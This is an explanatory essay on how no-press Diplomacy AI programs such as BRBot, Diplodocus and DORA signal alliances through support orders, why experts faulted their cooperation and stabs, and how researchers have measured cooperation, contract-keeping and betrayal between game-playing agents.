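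A support-hold is safer only in that it is more likely to match Austria's order. It achieves nothing unless someone attacks Serbia, and it doesn't protect an army that tries to move, gets blocked and is attacked at home on the same turn, because a unit ordered to move can't receive support for holding. But a matched support into Bulgaria may win Austria a centre. Austria will usually see a support-hold as friendly, even when its army has moved away and the support has no effect.

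The experts seem to have valued that gesture differently. The support-holds that Expert 3 liked in Diplodocus-Low's play may be among the supports that Expert 2 called meaningless. Expert 3 apparently considered whether the ally would understand them, and Expert 2 whether the ally gained anything from them. Expert 2's standard is stricter and probably becomes fairer as the game goes on. In 1901 a useless support may be the only way to signal interest in an alliance, but an ally who has received nothing else by 1905 has reason to be disappointed.

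### Commitments that nobody put into words

Without messages, a judge has to infer commitments from conduct, as Expert 2 did when praising Diplodocus-High for sparing weak allies.

This was praiseworthy because the program had the opportunity to attack. Two powers at opposite ends of the board will keep the peace whatever their intentions, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence of reliability. Judges learn more from the turns on which an attack would have succeeded and gained a centre. Even then, a power may have a selfish reason to hold back. If a weak Austria with two armies is all that stands between Italy and a strong Russia, Italy protects itself by sparing Austria. Austria may not care about the motive while it lasts, but a judge who wants to predict what Italy will do once Russia collapses should care.

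Players can also create expectations by accident. If Russia supports an Austrian army once as a friendly gesture, Austria may count on the same support next turn and leave the province otherwise undefended. If the province falls, Austria will blame Russia, even though Russia meant the support only as a one-time gesture. Experienced players allow for this to some extent, and expect a demilitarised border in a no-press game to last only while both sides are busy elsewhere. One contributor to YanksFan47's thread reports making and breaking alliances more often in gunboat than in games with messages, mostly because real alliances are harder to form. A judge who applied the standards of full-press play would find betrayals in nearly every no-press game.

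### When a stab counts against a player

None of the three experts treated a stab as wrong in itself. When DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally, Expert 1 criticised the attack as an example of bad strategy.

Writers on the game disagree about how much is needed to justify a stab. *Turkey for Experts* describes an older British school that taught players to pick an ally and stay loyal unless they saw a chance of reaching 18 centres, and not to stab "for a centre or two". Its writer, who learned the game in Britain, enjoyed stabbing too much to follow this strictly, found that doing it too often ruined a reputation for years, and recovered by playing some loyal games. By contrast, *The Good Ally* argues that alliances until death have nothing to do with what the game simulates, and that a player should aim first to survive, then to draw and then to win.

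Andrew Goff, the former world champion who reviewed SearchBot, thinks lying is a poor strategy even in a game that permits it. He told VICE, for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that when he is attacking someone he mostly admits it, because the victim would have found out anyway and will later have reason to believe him when he says he won't attack. Zijlstra likewise says that a player has to lie sparingly, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the next message. Their views are not independent, since Goff is also a co-author of the Cicero paper. Neither rules out stabs, but both argue that players shouldn't lose trust over small gains.

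In no-press play, a support-hold serves as a promise. If a player's support-holds have always been followed by peace, the recipient of the next one has good reason to trust it, but a stab that follows one makes the signal unreliable for the rest of the game. In an anonymous tournament like the one in 2022, that distrust doesn't carry over to later games. An expert who normally plays the same people at tournaments year after year may still disapprove of the stab, because in that setting it would hurt the player in later games.

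An early stab also sacrifices more of an ally's future help than a late one. Under the tournament's rules for ending games at random, and leaving aside wins and agreed draws, players could expect about six more years after finishing 1905 but only one and a half after finishing 1912. Suppose an ally's help is worth one percentage point of the final score per year, and a stab gains four points, roughly what the second power gained by taking centres from its ally in the example with 17, 10 and 7 centres. A stab at the end of 1905 would be a mistake, because the player would give up about six points to gain four, but at the end of 1912 it would be correct, because the player would give up only one and a half.

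This calculation leaves out anger. Expert 1 faulted DORA for not allowing for "vindictiveness", meaning that people who have been attacked may keep fighting back when it no longer helps them. A betrayed ally that spends the rest of the game on revenge does far more harm than the loss of its help. A program that assumes everyone will calmly choose the best move will therefore stab too often, and the experts would be right to criticize it for that.

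### Diplodocus enters an Austrian home centre

Zijlstra remembers a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which gunboat players would often see as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units to hold, although the supports had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this to mean that it wanted to work with him. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls a "crippling attack".

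Dharna and colleagues cite Diplodocus's play as a subtle way of signalling intentions. That description fits the middle of the story better than the beginning or the end, and a judge would have had to change their mind twice.

The first move is hard to read as friendly under any convention. If the Italian army was still there after an autumn turn, Austria lost the centre and could not build in it. A friendly player would normally leave before that, or at least help Austria take an equally good centre elsewhere. Zijlstra does not mention Italy doing either.

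The fleets are better evidence, because a fleet can never enter Vienna or Budapest, which are inland. Two new armies would have been much more alarming. But fleets can still attack Trieste, and Italy already had an army inside Austria. The support-holds add little, since the units that gave them were next to the Austrian units and could attack on any later turn. Italy had not withdrawn from anything, and nothing in Zijlstra's account suggests that it left its own territory as open as he left his. A strict judge might therefore have advised him to accept the help but keep his border guarded.

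This does not show that Diplodocus planned the deception. It works out a new policy on every turn, so it may have supported Austria while that was the best use of its units and attacked once the open border made attacking the better move. The result for Zijlstra was the same either way, so a judge who is asked whether the program is a good partner can set intention aside and look at how it behaves when its partner becomes vulnerable.

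One game can't answer that, particularly one that a player remembered because it was striking, but the records of Diplodocus's other games could. Someone could collect the cases in which it entered a neighbour's territory and then gave support-holds, and count how often lasting help followed and how often an attack did. If help usually followed, Diplodocus was sending an honest but unfamiliar signal and Zijlstra was unlucky. If Diplodocus attacked its neighbours just as often after these friendly orders as without them, the neighbours had no reason to open their borders.

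## How AI players' signals and alliances fail

The three experts found faults in all four programs, mostly with what happened after a friendly order. BRBot tried to befriend every other power, Diplodocus-Low dropped its allies too soon, and Diplodocus-High kept proposing alliances to players who had refused. DORA attacked its neighbours without considering that this would anger them. BRBot and Diplodocus-Low also gave supports that were useless or helped an opponent. Two years earlier, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had already listed signalling through orders and reciprocal behaviour among its questions for future work.

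Bakhtin and colleagues published the experts' remarks but did not test what caused the faults, so any explanation is an inference from how the programs learned and how they chose their orders.

### BRBot offers friendship to everyone

Expert 1 thought BRBot was "hyperactively" trying to cooperate. It sent friendly signals to every other power, which the expert thought was no better than sending none and even looked a little duplicitous.

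Suppose Austria thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia wants an alliance with it. Russia sends a friendly signal to 90% of the powers it wants as allies and to 10% of the others. If Austria receives one, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

$$P(\text{ally} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

The table shows how quickly the signal loses its value when Russia is less selective.

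| Signals to intended allies | Signals to others | Austria's belief after a signal | Austria's belief after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, Russia uses a unit's turn on the signal, but Austria learns nothing from it. Expert 1 described BRBot in roughly this way.

BRBot also kept stabbing when it saw an opportunity, so Expert 1 called its signalling superficial and doubted that it would work repeatedly. The same arithmetic shows why. Suppose Austria starts out thinking the first and last rows equally likely. A signal then raises its belief that Russia is friendly from 30% to 44%. Next, Austria sees Russia support a Turkish unit and attack Turkey a turn later. A selective Russia would have sent Turkey that signal only 10% of the time, and an indiscriminate one 90% of the time. Austria is now 90% sure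 that Russia signals to everyone, and the other players can draw the same conclusion. Russia's next friendly order raises Austria's belief from 30% to just 32%.

BRBot still scored well against people, so the fault can't have ruined its play. Players had little time per turn and may not have checked who else was getting the same offers. Expert 1 thought BRBot had the tools to cooperate but overused them, whereas Expert 2 saw no long-term plan behind its supports.

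### Supports that help an opponent or nobody

Expert 1's most embarrassing examples come from a game in which BRBot played Turkey. The bot supported a convoy from Greece to Smyrna, one of Turkey's three home centres, and supported other powers' moves into Armenia, which borders Smyrna and Ankara.

If Smyrna was empty and a foreign army landed there in autumn, Turkey lost a centre and one of the three places where it can build. If a Turkish unit was there, Turkey's support achieved nothing, because a power's support cannot help dislodge its own unit. Either way, the neighbours could conclude that Turkey would not defend its home territory very hard. Expert 1 thought that moves like these got BRBot attacked. Expert 3 also wrote that some of BRBot's supports suggested it was happy for a partner to take its centres.

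People sometimes do this on purpose. In YanksFan47's thread, taylornottyler enjoys guessing when somebody is about to take a territory, preferably taylornottyler's own, and supporting the move to confuse the whole board. Swordsman3003 replied that players should especially avoid moves that bring them no advantage even if they succeed. BRBot's support into Smyrna was such a move. A support-hold for a neighbour's unit usually offers some advantage, because the neighbour may be grateful for keeping its province.

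Expert 2's example is less obviously bad. In autumn 1901, Diplodocus-Low, playing Germany, ordered support for an English fleet to enter the Skagerrak, the sea between Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The expert called this questionable but did not explain why. England can usually gain its first new centre that turn by taking Norway or Belgium, while moving to the Skagerrak gains no centre. England was therefore unlikely to order the move, and if it had, its fleet would have ended up next to Denmark.

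The order must have come from a German fleet in Denmark, since Germany has only one fleet at that point and could not have reached the Skagerrak from anywhere else. That fleet could instead have tried to keep Russia out of Sweden, or helped England by supporting an English fleet in the North Sea to hold. English fleets often stay there in autumn 1901 to convoy an army, and they can receive that support while convoying. The Skagerrak order may still have signalled to England that Germany wanted it to go north. Expert 3, who read other games, found Diplodocus-Low's supports accurate, so this order may not be typical.

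### Diplodocus-Low drops alliances before they pay off

Diplodocus-Low was Expert 1's favourite program for cooperation, but it seemed to the expert to reassess its alliances every turn, so it sometimes undid its own good work before anyone had gained from it. The expert mentioned its games as Russia and Italy.

Many joint attacks take several turns. Suppose Austria supports a Russian army into Rumania in autumn. The next spring, Russia moves its fleet from Sevastopol into the Black Sea, where it can cut Turkish supports. That autumn, Russia supports Austria into Bulgaria. Russia gains a centre on the first turn, but Austria doesn't gain one until the third.

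If Russia has a 70% chance of sticking to the plan on each turn, it completes all three turns only 34% of the time. With a 95% chance per turn, it completes them 86% of the time. If Austria is equally likely to back out and the two decide independently, these figures fall to 12% and 74%. A player who seems fairly reliable on each turn can therefore be a poor partner for a plan that takes a year or more.

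Austria should take this into account before it helps. If helping Russia lowers Austria's final score by one percentage point and gaining Bulgaria raises it by two, the plan is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least half the time. Russia then has to be about 79% reliable per turn. In practice, Austria probably needs a larger margin, because allies tend to leave when their partner's border is open, not at random.

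SearchBot, an earlier program, had a similar fault. Gray and colleagues published Andrew Goff's comments on a game in which it played Italy. It attacked Vienna in 1902, had stopped attacking Austria by 1905, and then turned on Austria again by the same route through Piedmont. Goff complained of "another flip/flop" and thought that playing Italy requires patience. By the time the attack made progress in 1908, France had grown too big.

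SearchBot also once gave away a stab in advance. Playing Russia, it impressed Goff in 1903 by appearing to signal an alliance with Turkey successfully. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol. Goff would have preferred an army, both for tactical reasons and because the fleet tipped off Turkey. A player often needs to hide its intentions before changing sides, and builds make that difficult.

Reassessing alliances every turn also lets a program quickly leave an ally who turns out to be useless or hostile. Expert 3 praised Diplodocus-Low for generally choosing the right allies. Whether Expert 1 was right to object depends on how often the program left partners who were still cooperating.

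### Diplodocus-High keeps courting players who refuse

Expert 3 saw the opposite problem in Diplodocus-High. If a player declined its favourite alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing that alliance instead of looking for another. It also frequently tried to side with the player who was attacking it.

A few refusals should be enough to make a player look for another ally. Suppose Germany is 60% confident that France wants an alliance. A willing France would answer a friendly order with one of its own 70% of the time, while an unwilling France never would. If France doesn't respond, Germany's confidence falls to 31%, and after a second failure it falls to 12%. If Germany thinks England is 25% likely to be willing, it should now turn to England. Germany should give up sooner if France attacks. Each further offer uses a unit that could have defended against France, and England may meanwhile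 find another partner.

The other two experts described Diplodocus-High quite differently. Expert 1 thought that, as France, it accepted that it was under attack and fought on, with little interest in cooperating. Expert 2 admired its teamwork as Turkey but wrote that in other games it seemed to pick fights "against the entire world".

All three descriptions could be accurate. A program that picks one player to ally with and fights everyone else will look like an excellent ally if that player accepts. If that player refuses, the program will look stubborn to a reader who notices its offers and aggressive to one who notices its fights. Expert 3 did praise the offers themselves, and thought Diplodocus-High used supports as signals the way people do.

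### DORA makes too many enemies

Expert 3 said DORA tended to attack too many players at once and did not account for this turning them against it. Expert 2 likewise thought it attacked without first seeking the support it needed to win.

Provoking several neighbours at once is dangerous because units are scarce. If Turkey has four units, it can make at most two supported attacks, and only by leaving its home centres empty. If it provokes Russia, Austria and Italy, each has a reason to send units against it, and together they may well outnumber it three to one. They can agree to fight a shared enemy even if they don't like each other.

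Expert 1 said DORA overlooked vindictiveness, citing a game in which it played Turkey and repeatedly moved as if Russia would not attack. This mistake is dangerous because a Russian fleet in Sevastopol can enter the Black Sea in one turn and attack Ankara or Constantinople on the next.

The expert called DORA's use of supports to signal what it wanted "pretty good". DORA's main difficulty seems to have been predicting how people would respond.

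Gray and colleagues report that SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies when one power was about to win. In the game that Goff criticised, SearchBot was playing France and kept fighting Germany when it should have helped Italy stop a third player from reaching 18 centres.

### What the programs know about earlier turns

The networks behind all four programs receive very little information about the past. Bakhtin and colleagues give them the current board, the previous board and recent orders, encoded as in SearchBot. According to Gray and colleagues, that encoding goes back only to the last turn on which units moved. In spring 1905, for example, the networks receive the orders from autumn 1904 and any retreats and builds that followed, but nothing earlier.

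Suppose two games reach the same position in the same year through the same last set of orders. In one, Russia has been loyal to Austria for four years. In the other, Russia has stabbed Austria twice and has just given a friendly support. The networks receive the same input in both games, so they predict the same behaviour from Russia.

The map shows some of the game's history. After a stab, the attacker often has an army in the victim's territory or holds one of the victim's centres, and two powers that trust each other usually have few units on their border. But a refused offer may not show on the map.

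This may explain some of Diplodocus-High's persistence. In the example with Germany and France, a player who remembers both refusals lowers its estimate to 12%, while one who sees only the latest refusal and starts again from 60% every turn stays at 31%. The second player is always slightly more hopeful about France than about England.

The programs don't build a lasting model of individual players in any other way either. Diplodocus allows for several types of player when it predicts orders, but after the first turn it always gives these types the same probability, whatever a player has done. A human player who had been attacked by Russia three times, by contrast, would stop expecting it to behave like an average Russia.

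Gray and colleagues suggested that SearchBot's short memory may have been one reason it misjudged how other players would respond to an attack. Two other possible reasons were that it had fewer human examples to learn from in late positions and that it compared only a limited number of possible sets of orders each turn. They confirmed that in some positions none of the sets it compared would have stopped the leader. Diplodocus has a similar limit. It considers at most 30 likely sets of orders for each power, so it may sometimes miss the order that would have opened a new alliance.

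The search also plans only one turn's orders at a time and uses another network to evaluate the resulting positions, so an alliance continues only if cooperating looks best again next turn. That fits Expert 1's impression of Diplodocus-Low very well. But Diplodocus-High uses the same search with the same settings, and Expert 3 found it too faithful. Neither the search nor the short memory alone can explain why the programs seemed to fail in different ways.

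Researchers could test the effect of memory by training two versions of Diplodocus-High that differ only in how many past turns their networks receive. If the version with the longer history gave up on unwilling partners sooner, memory would be at least part of the cause.

### How training may have produced the different faults

An experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues suggests that training matters more than the search used during play. When they added Diplodocus's search to networks trained only to imitate people, the program's score against other programs hardly improved. The score improved a lot when they used networks trained with the same search. The experiment did not measure cooperation, but it gives a reason to examine training as a possible cause of failed alliances.

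BRBot trained against six players that followed the imitation policy. If people are less likely to attack a neighbour who has just supported them, the imitation policy should have learned that tendency, and BRBot could then have learned to support everyone as an easy way to stay safe. Human players remember a stab, but the network's input no longer included it by the following turn, so in training BRBot could also stab a neighbour and win it back with a support.

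Someone could test this explanation by adding a friendly support to the previous turn's orders in positions from human games. If the imitation policy did not become less likely to attack, the explanation would be wrong, and BRBot may just have been giving idle units something to do.

Lessons that work against one opponent can transfer badly to another. BRBot, an earlier program by Gray and colleagues, averaged 69% against six copies of the imitation model it was designed to beat, but 11% against six copies of SearchBot.

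BRBot's gifts to opponents may have a related cause. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the imitation policy blunders more often than the human-like players Diplodocus trained with. If BRBot's neighbours in training often failed to exploit an open border, BRBot may have learned to treat a foreign army in Armenia as fairly harmless. Comparing its predicted scores for such positions with the results of human games would show whether it underestimated the danger.

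The Skagerrak order may have more to do with a setting used during play. Diplodocus-Low gave that order in autumn 1901, just after its weight on human habits dropped from 0.01 to 0.0001. Suppose people would choose some odd support once in a thousand times. For the program to be as likely to choose that support as the usual orders, the estimated gain must be about seven percentage points at the higher weight, but only 0.07 points at the lower one. The network that estimates the value of positions could easily be wrong by 0.07 points.

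A higher weight might not weaken play much. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to a chess model that imitates fairly strong players. The model alone predicted such players' moves 53.2% of the time. Adding search raised this to 54.3% when it stayed moderately close to the model, but lowered it to 52.4% when it strayed further. Many of the settings that improved the predictions also made the program stronger. Chess has no allies to signal to, but the researchers also built a no-press Diplomacy program that predicted people's orders as well as imitation did and played much better. Rerunning Diplodocus-Low from autumn 1901 with several weights would show whether the Skagerrak support disappears. However, Expert 3 liked the supports of Diplodocus-High, which played with the same low weight, so the weight is probably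 not the whole explanation.

The two versions of Diplodocus trained with different partners. Suppose attacking an ally would gain one percentage point, and people in that position attack one time in 20. A player with a weight of 0.1 attacks 5.5% of the time, a player with 0.01 attacks 12.5% of the time, and a player with 0.0001 practically always attacks. Diplodocus-High trained with the first two kinds of player, and Diplodocus-Low trained with the first and third. If each version met its two kinds equally often, an ally would attack Diplodocus-High on about 9% of such turns and Diplodocus-Low on about 53%.

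Diplodocus-Low may therefore have learned that alliances seldom last and that it should take immediate gains, while Diplodocus-High learned that investing in an alliance improves its results. Researchers could test this by swapping the two programs' networks for evaluating positions and leaving everything else unchanged. If Diplodocus-High then changed allies more often, those networks would be the likely cause.

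Researchers should first check whether Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High differ in how they treat allies. Only Expert 1 complained that Diplodocus-Low was fickle, only Expert 3 complained that Diplodocus-High was stubborn, and the two experts read different games. Researchers could use the records of each program's 50 tournament games to count how often it attacked a power it had supported on the previous turn.

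The simplest explanation for DORA's fault is its training. DORA practised against copies of itself, none of which would keep up a costly war out of spite, and it predicts the other powers' orders from what it learned in those games. If a copy of DORA playing Russia would leave Turkey alone, DORA predicts that a human Russia will too, even after Russia has attacked.

There is some experimental evidence that this kind of training makes a program worse with outsiders. In their 2021 work on DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from human games and then played against itself, while a fixed imitation model suggested its orders. It averaged 36% against six copies of SearchBot after 50,000 training updates, but only 28% after 300,000. When the researchers let the suggestions change during training too, the average after 300,000 updates was 19%.

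Neither SearchBot nor DORA holds grudges, so these results show a growing mismatch with human-like play but don't isolate the effect of anger. To test that effect, researchers could take human games in which one player stabbed another and count how often the victim was still attacking the stabber two game years later, even though its units could have gained more elsewhere. They could then do the same for games among copies of DORA. If human victims were still attacking much more often, that would support Expert 1's diagnosis.

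## Measuring cooperation from orders and formal agreements

A program can check far more games than the three experts could, because the record of a finished game contains every order. But it needs a definition of cooperation in terms of orders, and the definitions researchers have tried leave out much of what the experts cared about. An order doesn't show why the player gave it, and deciding whether the player chose the right moment and the right partner takes judgement.

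### How often powers support each other, and with what effect

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate human players, and compared its cooperation with theirs using two ratios:

$$\text{cross-power support ratio} = \frac{\text{supports for other powers' units}}{\text{all supports}}$$

$$\text{effectiveness ratio} = \frac{\text{effective supports for other powers' units}}{\text{supports for other powers' units}}$$

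A support is effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The human figures come from games the researchers had collected, and the other figures come from 1,000 games in which programs played all seven powers. The last column of the table is the product of the two ratios.

| Players | Cross-power support ratio | Effectiveness ratio | Effective supports for others, per 1,000 supports |
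|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |
| DipNet variant that cannot see the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | Under 1 |

Human players gave about the same share of their supports to other powers whether or not they could send private messages, but with messages those supports were three times as likely to change the outcome. That makes sense, because allies who can talk can tell each other which orders need help.

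The first ratio means little on its own, as the last row shows. The variant in that row picked from a list of legal orders without knowing what was on the board. It had the highest cross-power support ratio of the programs, but only about one in 160 of those supports achieved anything.

Self-play made DipNet support other players more often but less usefully. Its strength rating hardly changed, so the difference appeared in the ratios but not in the rating. DipNet is long obsolete, but anyone can compute the same ratios from the records of newer programs.

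A small example shows how generous-looking play can be useless. Suppose Russia and Italy each order 50 supports in a game. Russia gives 20 of them to Austrian units:

- 11 times, Austria has ordered something else.
- Six times, Russia supports a unit to hold and nobody attacks it.
- Twice, Austria's attack would have succeeded anyway.
- Once, the support decides the outcome.

Russia's cross-power support ratio is 40% and its effectiveness ratio is 5%. Italy supports Austria only five times, for a support ratio of 10%, but three of those supports are decisive, for an effectiveness ratio of 60%. Russia seems four times as helpful as Italy by the first ratio, although Italy's support helped Austria more.

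The effectiveness ratio is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. Russia's six support-holds count as ineffective, though they may have deterred an attack. If Russia and Italy both support an Austrian attack on a lone Turkish army, Austria attacks with a strength of three against one. The attack would have succeeded with only one supporter, so neither support counts as effective. Unwanted support can also count as effective cooperation, as in the rulebook's example, where Russia's support pushes an Austrian army into Budapest against Austria's wishes.

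In Bakhtin and colleagues' review, Expert 2 complained about "meaningless" supports, which is fairly close to what this ratio measures. But 92% of the cross-power supports in human no-press games would also be meaningless if a support needed a visible effect to have meaning. Many of them were probably signals, and an expert can often tell a sensible signal from a pointless order by looking at who received it and when.

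*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* uses a more lenient test that counts every matched support as a success. Nine of Russia's 20 supports (45%) pass, although only one was decisive. This test is closer to what Expert 3 had in mind when praising Diplodocus-Low's accuracy.

The researchers applied the test to 1,000 games that each kind of program played against itself. The programs they had trained to find good replies to other players' likely orders gave other powers far fewer support-holds and far more supports for moves. A program trained with A2C, the self-play method Paquette and colleagues had used, gave both kinds of support less often, but a larger share of its supports matched the other power's orders. A high match rate can therefore come from helping only when the ally's order is obvious.

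This result seems to contradict the earlier one, in which self-play made DipNet support others more often. Part of the reason may be that Paquette and colleagues measured support for other powers as a share of all supports, while the 2020 study measured it as a share of all orders. Suppose two programs each give 200 orders. The first gives 40 supports, four of them for other powers, and the second gives ten supports, two of them for other powers. The second program devotes a larger share of its supports to others (20% against 10%) but a smaller share of its orders (1% against 2%). Researchers comparing programs therefore need to state which share they are using.

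### Peace and betrayal over several turns

A count of single supports can't identify an alliance. The 2020 study also measured how often powers left each other alone. By its definition, a power intrudes on another if it does any of the following:

- It orders a move into a province where the other has a unit.
- It moves into the other's supply centre, or stays in one during an autumn turn.
- It successfully supports or convoys somebody else's move of this kind.

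Two powers are in conflict on a turn if at least one intrudes on the other. The peace proportion is the share of turns without conflict, counting only turns when at least one of the two could have intruded on the other. England and Turkey therefore get no credit for peace while they are too far apart on the map to intrude on each other.

The peace correlation measures whether conflict between two players on one turn tends to be followed by conflict on the next. Suppose Austria and Russia are at peace for ten turns and then fight for ten, while Italy and France alternate between peace and conflict every turn. Both pairs have a peace proportion of 50%, but the peace correlation is 0.9 for Austria and Russia and −1 for Italy and France, whose peace never lasts long enough for them to plan together.

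In the study's games, the programs trained to find good replies were at peace less often than those that imitated people, but their relationships were about as stable. Training with A2C made peace less frequent and relationships less stable. If Expert 1 was right that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, Diplodocus-Low should have a lower peace correlation than Diplodocus-High.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) also used orders to define friendship and betrayal, in human games with messages. A stable friendship has at least two consecutive, reciprocated supports, spans at least three seasons, and never goes more than five seasons without a friendly act. It ends in betrayal if at least two hostile acts follow, and the player who commits the first is the betrayer. Hostile acts include invading the other player's territory and supporting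 that player's enemy.

In 249 online games, a friendship was about five times as likely to turn into hostility as hostility was to turn into friendship. A friendship had a 35% chance of ending after two seasons, but a 23% chance if the pair had helped each other for ten or more. Pairs at war had only a 7% chance of making peace after two seasons of fighting, and 5% after more than ten.

The researchers left out ambiguous evidence, such as two powers trying to enter the same empty province. Allies sometimes arrange this to keep the province empty, so counting every such clash as hostile would wrongly record conflict in some of the best partnerships.

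The strict definition also misses betrayals. For example, if Markus Zijlstra did not also support Italian units, he and Diplodocus never count as friends under this definition, so Diplodocus's attack on him does not count as a betrayal.

The timing of a stab is even harder to assess. A program can find the turn on which a stab took place, but a simple count gives a premature stab the same weight as a well-timed one, and an expert would weigh them differently.

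### Which powers have interests in common

To check Expert 3's opinion of Diplodocus-Low's choice of allies, a researcher needs a measure of which players are the right allies. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, Shared Interests Correlation Analysis (SICA).

SICA starts from a position and simulates what might happen next. A neural network draws plausible orders for every power, and another estimates how well each power stands in the position that results. After many simulations, each power has a list of estimated values, and the SICA value of two powers is the correlation between their lists:

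$$\text{SICA}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (u_{ik}-\bar{u}_i)(u_{jk}-\bar{u}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_{ik}-\bar{u}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (u_{jk}-\bar{u}_j)^2}}$$

Here $u_{ik}$ is the value for power $i$ in simulation $k$, and $\bar{u}_i$ is that power's average.

Suppose four simulations put Austria's chance of winning at 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%. Turkey's chances in the same simulations are 12%, 11%, 15% and 14%, and Italy's are 15%, 14%, 12% and 11%. Austria and Turkey tend to do well together, so their SICA value is 0.71. The value for Austria and Italy is −0.99, because Italy's chance falls as Austria's rises.

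To see whether people would agree, the researchers generated 30 random positions from different stages of the game. Two annotators, one strong player and one intermediate, took the side of one power in each position and marked the two friendliest and two most hostile other powers. They could leave the second choice blank.

The researchers then ranked the other powers by SICA and scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the annotator's choices. They used mean average precision, which is 1 if the choices always come first. Under the usual formula, a ranking that puts the two choices first and third scores 0.83. Even random rankings score above 0.5, because there are at most six powers to rank.

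| Annotator and choice | Random ranking | Ranking by centres owned | SICA | Ranking from the other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Strong player, friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Intermediate player, enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Intermediate player, friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.74 |

SICA beat both simple rankings in every row. It did least well at finding the strong player's friends, beating a ranking by centres by only 0.06. With 30 positions and one strong player, that gap could easily be luck. The annotators also agreed less about friends than about enemies. If that is generally true, some of the disagreement among the three experts of 2022 may come from different ideas about which ally a program should have chosen.

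A high SICA value doesn't always mean that two powers can help each other. Austria and England may both do well in simulations where Russia plays badly, even though they are too far apart to cooperate. The values also depend on the networks, so if the networks don't play like people, SICA may identify an ally that suits the program but not a human.

Most importantly, SICA describes the position, not the player's conduct. Russia may share Austria's interests and attack it anyway. To judge a program's choice of partner, an evaluator would have to compare the SICA values with the supports the program gave and the powers it did not attack. A program that kept supporting the power with the lowest value would probably deserve the same criticism that Diplodocus-High received for courting its attackers.

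### Agreements that a program can check

In a no-press game, people can disagree about what a player has committed itself to. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* by letting programs make formal agreements about the coming turn. They define a contract between players $i$ and $j$ as a pair of sets, $D = (R_i, R_j)$, which contain the orders that each player may give. A player breaks the contract by giving orders outside its set, so a breach can be identified from the orders without interpretation.

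The programs negotiated in one of two ways. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is peace for one turn, which takes effect if both propose it. Players at peace may not move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do any of these things. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

Under the more specific Propose-Choose protocol, each player may offer every other player one contract that fixes all the orders both will give. Each player then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it. A player can therefore have at most one partner per turn, and a player who receives a greedy offer will probably choose a better one.

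Under this protocol, the programs looked for contracts with the largest product of the two players' gains, known in game theory as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose Austria has a 10% chance of winning without a contract and Russia has 20%. One contract would raise these to 18% and 20.5%, and another to 13% and 23%. The first has the larger total gain, but its product is 8 × 0.5 = 4, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 for the second. The programs would choose the second, which Russia has a much better reason to accept.

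At first, the researchers made contracts binding. Programs that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical programs that couldn't. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 56% more often. Each comparison used 10,000 games.

The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their contracts.

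Two other kinds of program respond to a breach. A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to harm it, by choosing the orders that maximise

$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s')$$

where $V_i(s')$ is its own estimated chance of winning in the resulting position $s'$, and $V_j(s')$ is the offender's. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1, so a point taken from the offender was worth as much as a point gained. Suppose one set of orders leaves the Sanctioning Agent with 15% and the offender with 20%, and another leaves them with 13% and 12%. The Sanctioning Agent chooses the second, giving up two points to cost the offender eight.

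This is a simple version of the vindictiveness that Expert 1 accused DORA of overlooking, and it worked well as a deterrent. Refusing further contracts reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did.

The last agent, the Learned Deviator, keeps its contracts until breaking one would gain it enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate. The researchers tuned both thresholds for games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the contracts that fixed every order. In games where it broke a peace contract, it first did so on turn 82 on average. Those games lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of them.

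That figure overstates the gain from the breaches, because the program waited until it was already in a strong position. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts, and 1.0% more often with the others.

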